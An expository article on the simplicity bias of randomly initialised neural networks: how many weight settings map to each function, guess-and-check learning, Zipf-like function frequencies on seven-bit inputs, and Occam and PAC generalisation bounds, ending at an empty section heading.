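# Why wide neural networks with randomly drawn weights tend to fit data the way narrow networks do

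## Background: weights, functions and fitting the training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose weights that make the function give the right answers on a set of examples, and it usually gives right answers on other inputs too. This is surprising, because a large network can compute a vast number of functions that agree on the examples and disagree everywhere else. One proposed explanation is that many different choices of weights produce the same function, and a function simple enough for a small network tends to come from far more choices of a large network's weights than a complicated function does. Someone who drew weights at random until the function fitted the examples would therefore tend to get a function that a much smaller network could have computed, provided that some such function fits the examples.

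### Units, layers and weight settings

A neural network is built from units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. In the notation of the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a unit with weights w and bias b turns an input x into σ(w·x + b), where σ is the activation function. (This bias is unrelated to the "implicit bias" discussed below.) A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

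In a feedforward network, units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs only from the layer before it. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Since every unit in a layer usually feeds every unit in the next, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of linear pieces. As Shiu (2024) points out in *PHY 835*, a university lecture, one layer between input and output is enough to approximate any continuous function. However, that layer may have to be impractically wide, and a deeper network can produce more linear pieces with the same number of weights.

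A weight setting is a choice of values for all the weights and biases. The architecture, meaning the number of units and how they connect, determines which function each weight setting produces. Different settings can produce the same function, and this surplus of settings is called redundancy. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged. Similarly, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output.

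Training is the search for a weight setting that fits the training data, a list of inputs with their correct labels. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Each step replaces the weight setting θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of the examples.

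For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the training error is the fraction of training examples it mislabels. A network interpolates when its training error is zero. Its test error is the fraction of new examples from the same source that it mislabels, and a network with low test error generalises well. A network overfits when its training error is low but its test error is high.

### Networks that can memorise anything

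Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error by the complexity of the set of functions a model can represent, divided by the number of training examples. For neural networks, that complexity is roughly the number of weights, so the bounds become uninformative when a network has more weights than training examples, as modern networks typically do.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network able to fit random labels can still classify new images well when trained on true ones. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, and trained ordinary image networks on it with the training settings unchanged. A network with about 1.6 million weights fitted all of the random labels but scored 9.78% on the test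 images, where blind guessing scores 10%. With the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image, and it scored 85.75% on the test images. This was without data augmentation (extra training on altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which together raised the score only to 89.05%.

Memorising also takes few weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. The network that scored 85.75% could therefore have memorised the true labels too and still had a perfect training score. The usual training method can find such bad solutions. In a toy demonstration from the conference slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023), SGD with a deliberately "poisoned" loss arrives at a network that fits 11 training examples and fails on five test examples.

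True labels, unlike random ones, connect the training images to images outside the training set, and this affects how networks behave on unseen images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. With true labels, the networks largely agreed on the test images. All 20 then received the same random labels. They converged on the training images, but on the test images they became more confident and disagreed more strongly, and the label given to a test image was spread evenly over the ten classes as the starting point varied. It seems that many unrelated functions fit random labels equally well, and that the starting point determines which one a network learns.

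Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces much of this behaviour with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that grows with the power of x. The polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly, yet it fits a sensible curve to structured data. Wilson argues that a flexible model needs only a soft preference for simple solutions, not a ban on complicated ones. That seems right, and it resolves the apparent paradox, but it doesn't explain where a network's preference comes from. Wilson built the polynomial's preference into the training objective, whereas Zhang and colleagues' network generalised even when trained without weight decay. Wilson allows that an architecture can supply a preference.

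### Two possible sources of the preference

Implicit bias is a tendency to learn some interpolating functions rather than others, even though the training objective does not favor them. The older and still more common view is that this bias comes from the training method. Vardi (2022) surveys the evidence in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. The clearest case is linear regression with more weights than examples, where infinitely many weight settings fit the data exactly. Gradient descent finds the one nearest its starting point, so if it starts near zero it ends with small weights, for which standard theory gives good guarantees. The results for deep ReLU networks are patchier, and Vardi notes that nobody knows whether the resulting guarantees are tight enough to match practice.

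The other candidate is the map from weight settings to functions. If simple functions have more weight settings than complicated ones, then even a search with no preference for simplicity will find them more often. This part of the implicit bias is called the architectural bias. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that architecture matters. A plain network with three layers of 512 units, and slightly more weights than the image network above, also fitted all the true labels under SGD, but it classified only 52.39% of the test images correctly. This comparison doesn't isolate the architectural bias, however, because changing the architecture also changes the path that SGD takes.

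A cleaner test removes the training method altogether. Guess and check starts with a prior over weights, a probability distribution chosen before seeing any data and usually uniform or Gaussian. It repeatedly draws a weight setting from the prior and keeps the first one that interpolates the training data. It uses no gradients, and each draw is independent of the last. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, note that the outcome is statistically the same as a single draw from the prior conditioned on fitting the data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, call a uniform draw from the interpolating settings the "dumbest possible" learning rule, and study it because any generalisation it achieves cannot come from an optimiser. That generalisation still depends on the choice of prior.

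Guess and check is feasible only with few training examples, because the expected number of draws is one divided by the probability that a single draw fits, and that probability shrinks quickly as examples are added. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, the paper behind the slides just mentioned, Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran it on small training sets and reported test accuracy comparable to that of SGD, though later experiments have produced conflicting results.

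Their explanation is called the volume hypothesis. The volume of a set of weight settings is its probability under the prior, and the volume of a function is the probability that weights drawn from the prior compute it. The hypothesis is that, among interpolating weight settings, those that generalise well have much more volume than those that do not. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, accept this as a description but doubt that it can serve as a foundation. Whether a weight setting generalises well depends on the correct labels outside the training set, while an architecture's tendency to favour simple functions exists before there are any labels. They would treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of that tendency.

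The idea predates the current debate. In *Exhaustive Learning*, Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) exhaustively explored an ensemble of small networks with binary weights. They showed that the learning curve, which plots average generalisation against the number of examples, depends only on how generalisation ability is distributed over the ensemble before learning. For a small enough network, one can do this kind of calculation by hand.

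### A network with eighty-one weight settings

Suppose a unit with no bias takes a single number x as input and computes a·ReLU(bx), where a and b each take one of the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. It has nine equally likely weight settings. In five of them a or b is 0, so the unit computes the zero function. The other four settings give four different functions, ReLU(x), −ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and −ReLU(−x). Each is a ramp that is flat on one side of zero and slopes up or down on the other. So a uniform choice of weights gives a non-uniform distribution over functions, in which the zero function has a volume of 5/9 and each ramp has a volume of 1/9.

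A network that sums the outputs of two such units has 9 × 9 = 81 weight settings, but these produce only 13 different functions.

| Function | Number of such functions | Settings for each | Settings in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| A single ramp, such as ReLU(x) | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| A right-hand and a left-hand ramp together: x, −x, the absolute value of x, or its negative | 4 | 2 | 8 |
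| A doubled ramp, such as 2·ReLU(x) | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The network computes zero in 29 settings. Both units compute zero in 5 × 5 = 25 of these, and in the other 4 they compute opposite ramps that cancel. To get ReLU(x), one unit must compute that ramp, which it can do in only one way, while the other computes zero in any of five ways. Either unit can compute the ramp, so there are 2 × 5 = 10 settings. For |x|, one unit must compute ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x), which gives 2 settings because either unit can compute either ramp. For 2·ReLU(x), both units must compute ReLU(x), which happens in only 1 setting.

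Suppose the training data consist of one example, x = 1 with label 1. The zero function doesn't fit because it gives 0 at x = 1, and 2·ReLU(x) doesn't fit because it gives 2. Only three functions fit: ReLU(x) with 10 settings, |x| with 2 and x with 2. So 14 of the 81 settings fit, and guess and check needs about six draws on average to find one. It returns ReLU(x) with probability 10/14, or about 71%.

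The three functions agree on every positive input and disagree on every negative one, and the training example contains no information about negative inputs. Choosing evenly among the three functions would give ReLU(x) 33% of the time. Choosing evenly among the weight settings that fit the data gives it 71% of the time, because ReLU(x) needs only one unit and there are five ways to make the other unit idle. A two-unit network with random weights that fits the data therefore usually computes a function that a single unit could compute. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) use the same construction for networks of any depth. They have a wide network, the student, copy the units of a narrow one, the teacher, and then count the ways to make the spare units irrelevant.

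Whether the preference helps depends on the function that produces the labels. If that function is a teacher with one unit, ReLU(x), then 10 of the 14 interpolating settings are correct everywhere, and a second example, x = −1 with label 0, eliminates the other four. If the correct function is instead |x|, then after the first example 12 of the 14 settings are wrong on every negative input, and the volume hypothesis is false for this network and this data. A second example, x = −1 with label 1, leaves only the two settings that compute |x|. The weights and their prior are the same for both functions, a point that Pakman and colleagues emphasize.

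Widening the network to three units lowers the share of fitting settings that compute ReLU(x) from 71% to 56%. There are now 729 settings, of which 150 fit the first example and 84 compute ReLU(x). The number of different functions that fit has risen from three to five, so an even choice among them would give ReLU(x) only 20%.

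## Networks on seven binary inputs: which functions random weights produce

The two-unit network above has 81 weight settings, few enough to list. For a larger network, we can draw weight settings at random and count how often each function turns up, provided the inputs are simple enough that some functions turn up more than once. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* for a network that takes seven binary inputs and returns 0 or 1.

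Seven bits have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, with about 2,000 weights and biases in all. The three researchers checked that it can compute almost all of these functions. If every function had the same volume, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

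### How often each function appears

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion weight settings from Gaussian and uniform priors of several widths, and ranked the resulting functions by frequency. The function at rank r had a frequency close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89r), which is a form of Zipf's law. The most common function therefore accounts for about 1% of all draws and the tenth most common for about 0.1%. The choice of prior made very little difference.

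If the law holds down to the last rank, volumes span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰. Since 1/r falls slowly, the ten billion most common functions would together hold only about a quarter of the total volume. A common function is far more likely than any particular rare one, but there are so many rare functions that most draws would produce one of them.

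To judge whether the common functions are simple, one would ideally use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a measure based on a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything that came before, so a regular string has few words. The Lempel-Ziv complexity of a 128-bit string is 7 (log₂ 128) times the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, except that the two constant strings are assigned the value 7. For example, the function that returns its last input bit has the outputs 010101… when the inputs are in numerical order. This string splits into three words (0, 1, and one long word that repeats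 the pattern to the end), so its complexity is 21.

In a sample of 10⁸ weight settings, every function that appeared often had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the highest frequency found at each complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. Results were similar with other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function. They were also similar for a four-layer convolutional network (the usual type for images) that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, although the functions' probabilities in that case came from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

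### A limit on complex functions, but no guarantee for simple ones

To explain the pattern, Valle Pérez and colleagues invoke a bound from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly one can describe individual objects:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the volume of the function f, K(f) is its estimated complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f.

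Someone who knows the architecture and the prior could, in principle, go through all the weight settings, work out the volume P of every function, and give functions with larger volumes shorter binary codewords. A codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits is enough, by standard coding theory, so a function with volume 1/1024 needs about ten bits. The architecture and the codeword together describe the function completely. The architecture's description is brief and the same for every function, so a function with a large volume has a short description. Having a short description is what it means to be simple, so a complex function cannot have a large volume.

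This argument does not show that volumes differ, because a map that gave all 2¹²⁸ functions the same volume would also satisfy the bound. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) gives a real example, a map with one adjustable number μ that favours simple outputs when μ varies between 0 and 4 but produces its outputs about equally often when μ is fixed at 4. The bias in neural networks is therefore an empirical finding, and the bound only limits the form it can take.

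The bound also allows simple functions to be rare. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2019) found many outputs that were both simple and rare in several kinds of map, including a single unit with seven inputs and coarsely rounded weights. They argue that a map produces such an output only from specially arranged inputs (for a network, specially arranged weights), and that these arrangements are scarce. As a result, outputs whose probability is at least Δ bits below the bound (smaller by a factor of 2^Δ or more) together have a probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor. For Δ = 10 that is 0.2%. Random draws will therefore seldom produce a simple but rare function, even if it is the correct one.

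### How many input bits must change

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes by the sign of the output. Instead of measuring simplicity by compressibility, they called a function simple if many input bits have to be flipped to change the class, a property they could prove theorems about.

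For a function picked uniformly from all those that sort n-bit strings into two classes, flipping a single well-chosen bit almost always changes the class, and flipping bits at random changes it after two flips on average. By contrast, De Palma and colleagues proved that for very wide ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and large n, the nearest string of the other class is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away, and the number of random flips needed to change the class grows in proportion to n.

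A rough calculation explains the second result. Suppose the output has variance Q over random draws of the weights. Flipping one of the n input bits changes the output by a random amount with variance at most about 4Q/n. If successive changes are independent, the total change after h flips has variance 4hQ/n. This variance reaches Q at about h = n/4, where the change is large enough to reverse the output's sign. In simulations with two hidden layers, the number of flips needed was closer to n/3.

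The distance to the nearest string of the other class grows much more slowly. In an exhaustive search, 45.4% of strings were still one flip from the other class at n = 50, and 29.1% were at n = 150. The theorem is therefore more informative about images than about seven-bit inputs. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, the formula gives 4.3 flips, and De Palma and colleagues measured about the same distance from random strings even after training networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Test images that these networks classified correctly were about 10.5 flips from the other class, compared with 2.3 for those they misclassified.

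The theorem also implies that parity is rare, even though it is simple. Parity is 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd and 0 otherwise. A very short program computes it, but flipping any one input bit changes its value. De Palma and colleagues conclude that its volume is exponentially small in n.

### What sets the typical complexity

The experiments so far used mostly ReLU networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) varied the architecture to find which parts produce the preference. They gave random networks two continuous inputs, computed the output at every point of a grid, and treated the result as a greyscale image. They then split the image into waves with a Fourier transform and measured complexity as the average frequency, weighted by each wave's strength. Measures based on polynomials and on Lempel-Ziv compression correlated closely with this one.

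| Component | Effect on the complexity of a random network |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Low complexity at every depth and weight scale |
| Smoothed relatives of ReLU, such as GELU | Low complexity, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling a layer's values to a standard mean and spread) | Removes the effect of weight scale |
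| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Keep complexity near the lowest levels at any depth |
| Gates (multiplying two internal signals together) | Raise complexity, even with ReLU |
| Width | No effect |

Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, multiplying all the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by c scales its output without changing its shape. A tanh unit, by contrast, changes from a gentle slope to an abrupt step as its weights grow. The result for width matters for wide networks in general. Extra units let a network compute more functions, but the functions that random weights produce look no more complicated.

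As a control, Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference among frequencies. It has one layer of sine units with fixed input weights, one unit for each wave, and its random draws look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it useless in practice. They also repeated the guess-and-check experiment of Chiang and colleagues. Networks still generalised well when they changed the loss function, but not when they used the control network. This is good evidence that fitting the training data is not enough and that the random draws must also come from a suitable architecture.

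The pattern extends to the transformer, the architecture behind language models. Teney and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random weights for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and generated 100 tokens (word fragments) with each set. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the GELU activations with ReLU made them more compressible, while tanh or sine made them less so.

### Large weights and the chaotic regime

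In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied only the standard deviation σ of the Gaussian prior over weights, from 1 to 8, whereas swapping one architecture for another changes many things at once. They returned to seven binary inputs and used a network with ten layers of 40 tanh units. At large σ, such a network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

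Networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 were trained to fit 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64, and this was repeated from 1,000 random starts. When the target function was simple, the σ = 8 networks made many more errors than the σ = 1 networks. When it was very complex, both did badly. Picking uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

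The preference for simplicity was still surprisingly strong at σ = 8, where Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions had about 10²⁵ times the average volume. But it was not strong enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if each has a volume of about 2^−K, the two factors cancel and a random draw is about equally likely to have any complexity. They found roughly this at σ = 1, where the tanh network behaves much like a ReLU network. If volume fell only as 2^(−0.9K), a function of complexity 100 would still have 2⁹⁰ times less volume than one of complexity near zero. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100, so together they would outweigh the simplest ones by a factor of about a thousand.

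An even spread over complexities is a weaker preference for simplicity than Teney and colleagues report for ReLU networks, where virtually every draw was simple. The two results concern different inputs and different measures, so they need not conflict. An even spread also seems to be enough for good generalisation. In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded all functions above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit, the error of uniform picking grew in proportion. Once the limit had passed the complexity of the target, allowing more complex functions hardly changed the error of the σ = 1 network.

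One weakness of the design is that σ also sets the starting point of gradient descent, so changing it alters the training as well as the volumes. Mingard and colleagues reply that the volumes, combined with each function's chance of fitting the data, predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions fairly well. That result does not settle how closely SGD follows volume in general. Larger σ and more layers also made generalisation worse on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The networks used there were too large for the same calculation, so the image results are evidence only by analogy.

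### Targets for which the preference is a handicap

Teney and colleagues also trained networks on increasingly complex targets. The inputs were lists of integers, and the label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three divisors but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions after the researchers scaled up the signals entering each unit to favour more complex functions. Some activations failed even after tuning, so matching the complexity of the target is not enough for a network to generalise.

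The preference for simple functions can also lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. In another of their experiments, the training labels matched both a handwritten digit and the colour of a band beside it. Networks biased toward the simplest functions relied on the colour. Reliance on the digit was highest in networks biased toward functions of intermediate complexity, and fell in those biased toward more complex ones.

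More recent work finds that the amount of data matters too. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) model a trained network as if it minimised the length of a two-part message: a description of the function and the information needed to correct its predictions. The description of a given function has a fixed length, but the corrections grow with the number of examples, so a more complex function that predicts better shortens the whole message only when there is enough data. They tested this on coloured digits that also carried watermarks identifying each image's source. With few examples, networks relied on colour, which was an unreliable cue, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape. When the competing cue was the watermark, which is complicated to learn and fails on new sources, the preference for simplicity kept networks from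 relying on it until there was a lot of data.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Strengthening the preference for simplicity improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, while weakening it improved resistance to images that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes. The paper also found that complexity is hard to measure at this scale. As the activations of one CLIP model were smoothed, an existing measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while the paper's own measure, which compares sensitivity to coarse and fine image detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

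### Simple is not the same as narrow

These studies count the functions that random networks produce before any fitting to data. The outcome of guess and check depends on how the volume of the correct function compares with the total volume of the wrong functions that fit the same examples. Random networks usually produce simple functions, but that does not settle this comparison for a particular target.

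Nor do the measures of complexity count how many units a function needs. The smallest Boolean expression comes closest, while the others measure compressibility or smoothness. Parity illustrates the difference. If s is the number of ones among seven input bits, a single hidden layer of seven ReLU units computes parity exactly:

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s−1) + 2·ReLU(s−2) − 2·ReLU(s−3) + 2·ReLU(s−4) − 2·ReLU(s−5) + 2·ReLU(s−6)

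The sum is 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd. A network with 40 units per layer can contain a copy of this one with many units to spare. Parity is simple if judged by the width it requires, although no function is more complex by the measure De Palma and colleagues use.

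## Programs written as random bits: how a function's share of settings limits the error

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that guess and check will probably generalise if the correct function has a large enough share of the settings for the number of training examples. This holds whatever the other functions are, so we don't need to work out their shares. They illustrate this with computer programs, because a program's share is easy to work out.

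### Spare bits after an END marker

Suppose each setting is a string of C bits, and all 2^C strings are equally likely. Programs are written in a fixed language, and each one ends with END, a pattern of bits that occurs nowhere else in it. The computer reads a string up to the first END and ignores the rest. If a string has no END, or the bits before it aren't a valid program, the computer runs a default program that always outputs 0.

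If a program's description is c bits long, including the marker, a random string of C bits produces the program whenever its first c bits match the description. The remaining C − c bits can be anything, so 2^(C−c) of the 2^C strings produce the program, a share of 2^−c that doesn't depend on C. The function the program computes may have a larger share, since other programs may compute it too.

For example, suppose the marker is 11 and the description is 0011. The share of strings that begin with 0011 is 1/16 whether the strings have 6 bits (4 out of 64) or 20 bits (65,536 out of 1,048,576).

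The bound from algorithmic information theory discussed above limits how large a share complex functions can have, but it allows simple functions to be rare. Here the coding also gives a lower bound, because every function with a short program has a share of at least 2^−c.

### Two ways to lose the effect

The floor depends on the spare bits after the marker. If a string had to stop at its marker, the settings would be all the valid descriptions of at most C bits, each equally likely. A short description would then count once, like a long one, and its share would shrink as C increased and allowed longer descriptions. The table shows the description 0011 under both codings.

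| Maximum length C | Share of 0011 if spare bits follow the marker | Share of 0011 if strings stop at the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/16 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 1/16 | 1/88 |
| 20 | 1/16 | 1/10,945 |
| 40 | 1/16 | 1/165,580,140 |

Both codings can express the same programs, and both priors are uniform over settings. But with the second coding, guess and check needs a number of examples that depends on the size of the student, C, rather than on the length of the correct program, unless many descriptions compute the same function.

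The effect also disappears if the learner chooses, among the strings that fit the data, the one with the highest prior probability. With spare bits, every string has the same probability, 2^−C, so all the strings that fit are tied. Unless the learner breaks the tie at random, which is guess and check, it could pick a bad string, and the prior would offer no protection. Short programs have an advantage because many strings produce them, and a rule that scores each string separately does not count those strings.

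One could fix this rule by giving each description of length c a prior probability of 2^−c. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that this works only because it builds the preference for short programs into the prior. When programs have spare bits, a uniform prior produces this preference.

### From a share to a guarantee

The general argument applies to any prior and any kind of student. Let p be the teacher probability, the chance that one random draw gives the same labels as the teacher on the data distribution. If the teacher is a 100-bit program, p is at least 2^−100.

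Start with a list of K functions that someone wrote down before seeing any data. Suppose that one of them has an error of at least ε, meaning that it mislabels at least a fraction ε of inputs. The chance that it labels N independent examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)^N, which is no more than e^(−εN). There are at most K such functions on the list, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most K·e^(−εN). This is no more than δ if

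N ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list that fits the data has an error below ε. This is the standard bound for finite classes. It depends on K only through its logarithm, so making the list a thousand times as long adds only 6.9 to the numerator.

The random draws in guess and check do not depend on the data, so we can treat the whole sequence of functions as if it were drawn before the training data were collected. The search then goes through this sequence and stops at the first function that fits. A copy of the teacher turns up after 1/p draws on average, and it fits any training data the teacher has labelled, so the search never goes past it. The search therefore chooses from a fixed list of roughly 1/p functions, and setting K = 1/p gives N ≈ (−ln p + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

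The only complication is that the search stops at a random point that depends on the training data, so the number of functions examined is not fixed and the finite-class bound does not apply directly. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore fix a generous number of draws, τ, in advance. The chance that the first τ draws contain no copy of the teacher is (1 − p)^τ, and about ln(2/δ)/p draws are enough to bring it down to δ/2. If they do contain a copy, the search stops within those τ draws, whatever the training data. Buzaglo and colleagues then apply the finite-class bound to all τ functions, allowing a further δ/2 chance of failure.

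This list is longer than 1/p by a factor of ln(2/δ), which is 3.7 when δ = 0.05. Because only the logarithm matters, the extra length adds just 1.3 to the numerator. After rounding up the small terms, Buzaglo and colleagues arrive at

N = (−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

With more examples than this, guess and check has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a function with error below ε, provided that p < 1/2 and δ < 1/5. The proof requires the teacher to fit every training example, so it does not cover wrong labels.

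For a 100-bit program, −ln p is at most 100 × 0.693 = 69.3. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the other term is 3 × 3.69 = 11.1, so N = 80.4/0.1, or 804 examples. Each additional bit in the program requires about seven more examples. N does not depend on the string length C, whereas applying the finite-class bound to all million-bit strings would require about 6.9 million examples.

The guarantee concerns examples and not computing time. The search may need as many as 2^100 draws on average, or about 10³⁰.

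### The same result from comparing volumes

We can also reach this conclusion without a stopping time, by comparing volumes directly. We call a function bad if its error is at least ε. Before any data arrive, the bad functions have a total volume of at most 1. Each of them fits N examples with probability at most e^(−εN), so the bad functions that fit all N have a volume of at most e^(−εN) on average. The teacher fits every example, so its volume p always remains. A random setting that fits the data therefore gives a bad function with probability at most e^(−εN)/p.

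This probability falls to δ when N = (−ln p + ln(1/δ)) / ε, which is 724 examples for the 100-bit program. The volumes of individual wrong functions do not matter, because their total cannot exceed 1 however they divide the rest of the space, and the part of that total that still fits the data shrinks exponentially as examples are added, while p stays the same.

### The share of bad interpolators

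The guarantee so far averages over training sets. A failure rate of 5% could mean that 5% of the interpolating volume is bad for every training set, or that all of it is bad for one training set in twenty. A corollary by Buzaglo and colleagues concerns a single training set. If

N > (−ln p + 6 ln(2/δ)) / ε

then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, bad functions make up less than a fraction δ of the interpolating volume.

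The proof uses the earlier result with δ² in place of δ, so the bad share is at most δ² on average over training sets. By Markov's inequality, the bad share then reaches δ with probability at most δ, because reaching it more often would push the average above δ².

Solving for δ gives the rate at which the bad share shrinks:

δ = 2 exp(−(εN + ln p)/6)

For the 100-bit program and ε = 0.1, the corollary gives these limits:

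| Training examples | Limit on the bad share, δ |
|---|---|
| 915 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 0.0003% |
| 2,000 | 0.00000007% |

The decline is exponential, but it begins only once εN exceeds −ln p, at about 693 examples here. With fewer examples, there is no guarantee. The 6 in the formula is larger than necessary. Combining the comparison of volumes with Markov's inequality replaces it with a 2, which lowers the limit at 1,000 examples from 1.2% to about 0.00002%.

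Another version by Buzaglo and colleagues separates failures caused by the draws from failures caused by the training data. Here a sequence of draws counts as good if guess and check succeeds with it on at least 95% of training sets. For the 100-bit program and ε = 0.1, 776 examples are enough to make all but one sequence in a million good. Another 14 examples reduce the exceptions to one in a trillion. A result that generalises badly is therefore much more likely to come from an unrepresentative training set than from an unlucky sequence of draws.

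They also prove a version that assumes no teacher and uses the number of draws T that the search took. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the error of the result is at most

(ln T + 2 ln ln(T + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / N

The bound is uninformative when labels are random, as it should be. If each label is a coin flip, any given function fits all N of them with probability 2^−N, so the search typically needs a number of draws T of around 2^N. Then ln T is about 0.69N, and the bound on the error exceeds 69%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from guessing. When a simple teacher generates the labels, T stays near or below 1/p regardless of N, so the bound improves as N grows.

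### Occam bounds and minimum description length

A guarantee of this kind is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε. PAC results based on short descriptions go back to *Occam's razor* by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987). They showed that a method is a PAC learning algorithm if it can find, in polynomial time, a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with any sequence of observations. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, which Keinath-Esmail (2023) strengthened in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. It applies to classes in which adding a list of exceptions to a function gives another function in the class. Such a class is PAC learnable only if it can be learned by finding short hypotheses.

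Any probability distribution P over functions, fixed in advance, can define the description length of a function f as ln(1/P(f)), even if f is not written as a string. The minimum description length rule then chooses the most probable function that fits the data. The teacher fits the data and has probability p, so the chosen function has probability at least p. At most 1/p functions can be that probable, because probabilities add up to 1. The list of these functions is fixed in advance, so the finite-class bound applies and gives N = (−ln p + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

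A random draw thus needs about as many examples as a deliberate search for the simplest explanation. Buzaglo and colleagues consider this unsurprising and find it more interesting that a uniform prior over settings can produce a large p. The rule must compare functions, because it has the defect described earlier when applied to single strings of equal probability.

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, argues that such bounds work because short programs are few. Simplicity plays no part in the proofs, so the bounds don't show that simple functions are more likely to be true. Shalizi's counterexample takes a numbered list of all possible rules and keeps only those with numbers of the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long. With 1,000 examples there are only 168 of them, so the chance that one with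 an error of 1% or more fits every example is below 0.8%. The same guarantee therefore applies to long rules as to short ones, as long as the set of allowed rules is small and chosen in advance.

The objection seems right, and it also applies to guess and check. Nothing in the proof requires the teacher to be simple. If a strange coding gave a large share to some convoluted function, random search would learn that function from few examples and would do poorly on simple ones. The bound implies good generalisation when p is large, but whether the functions people want to learn have a large p depends on the architecture and the world. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, stress that the PAC setting is also restrictive, because it assumes noiseless examples drawn independently from one distribution. The error ε therefore refers to new inputs from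 the same distribution as the training data.

### PAC-Bayes: averages over draws

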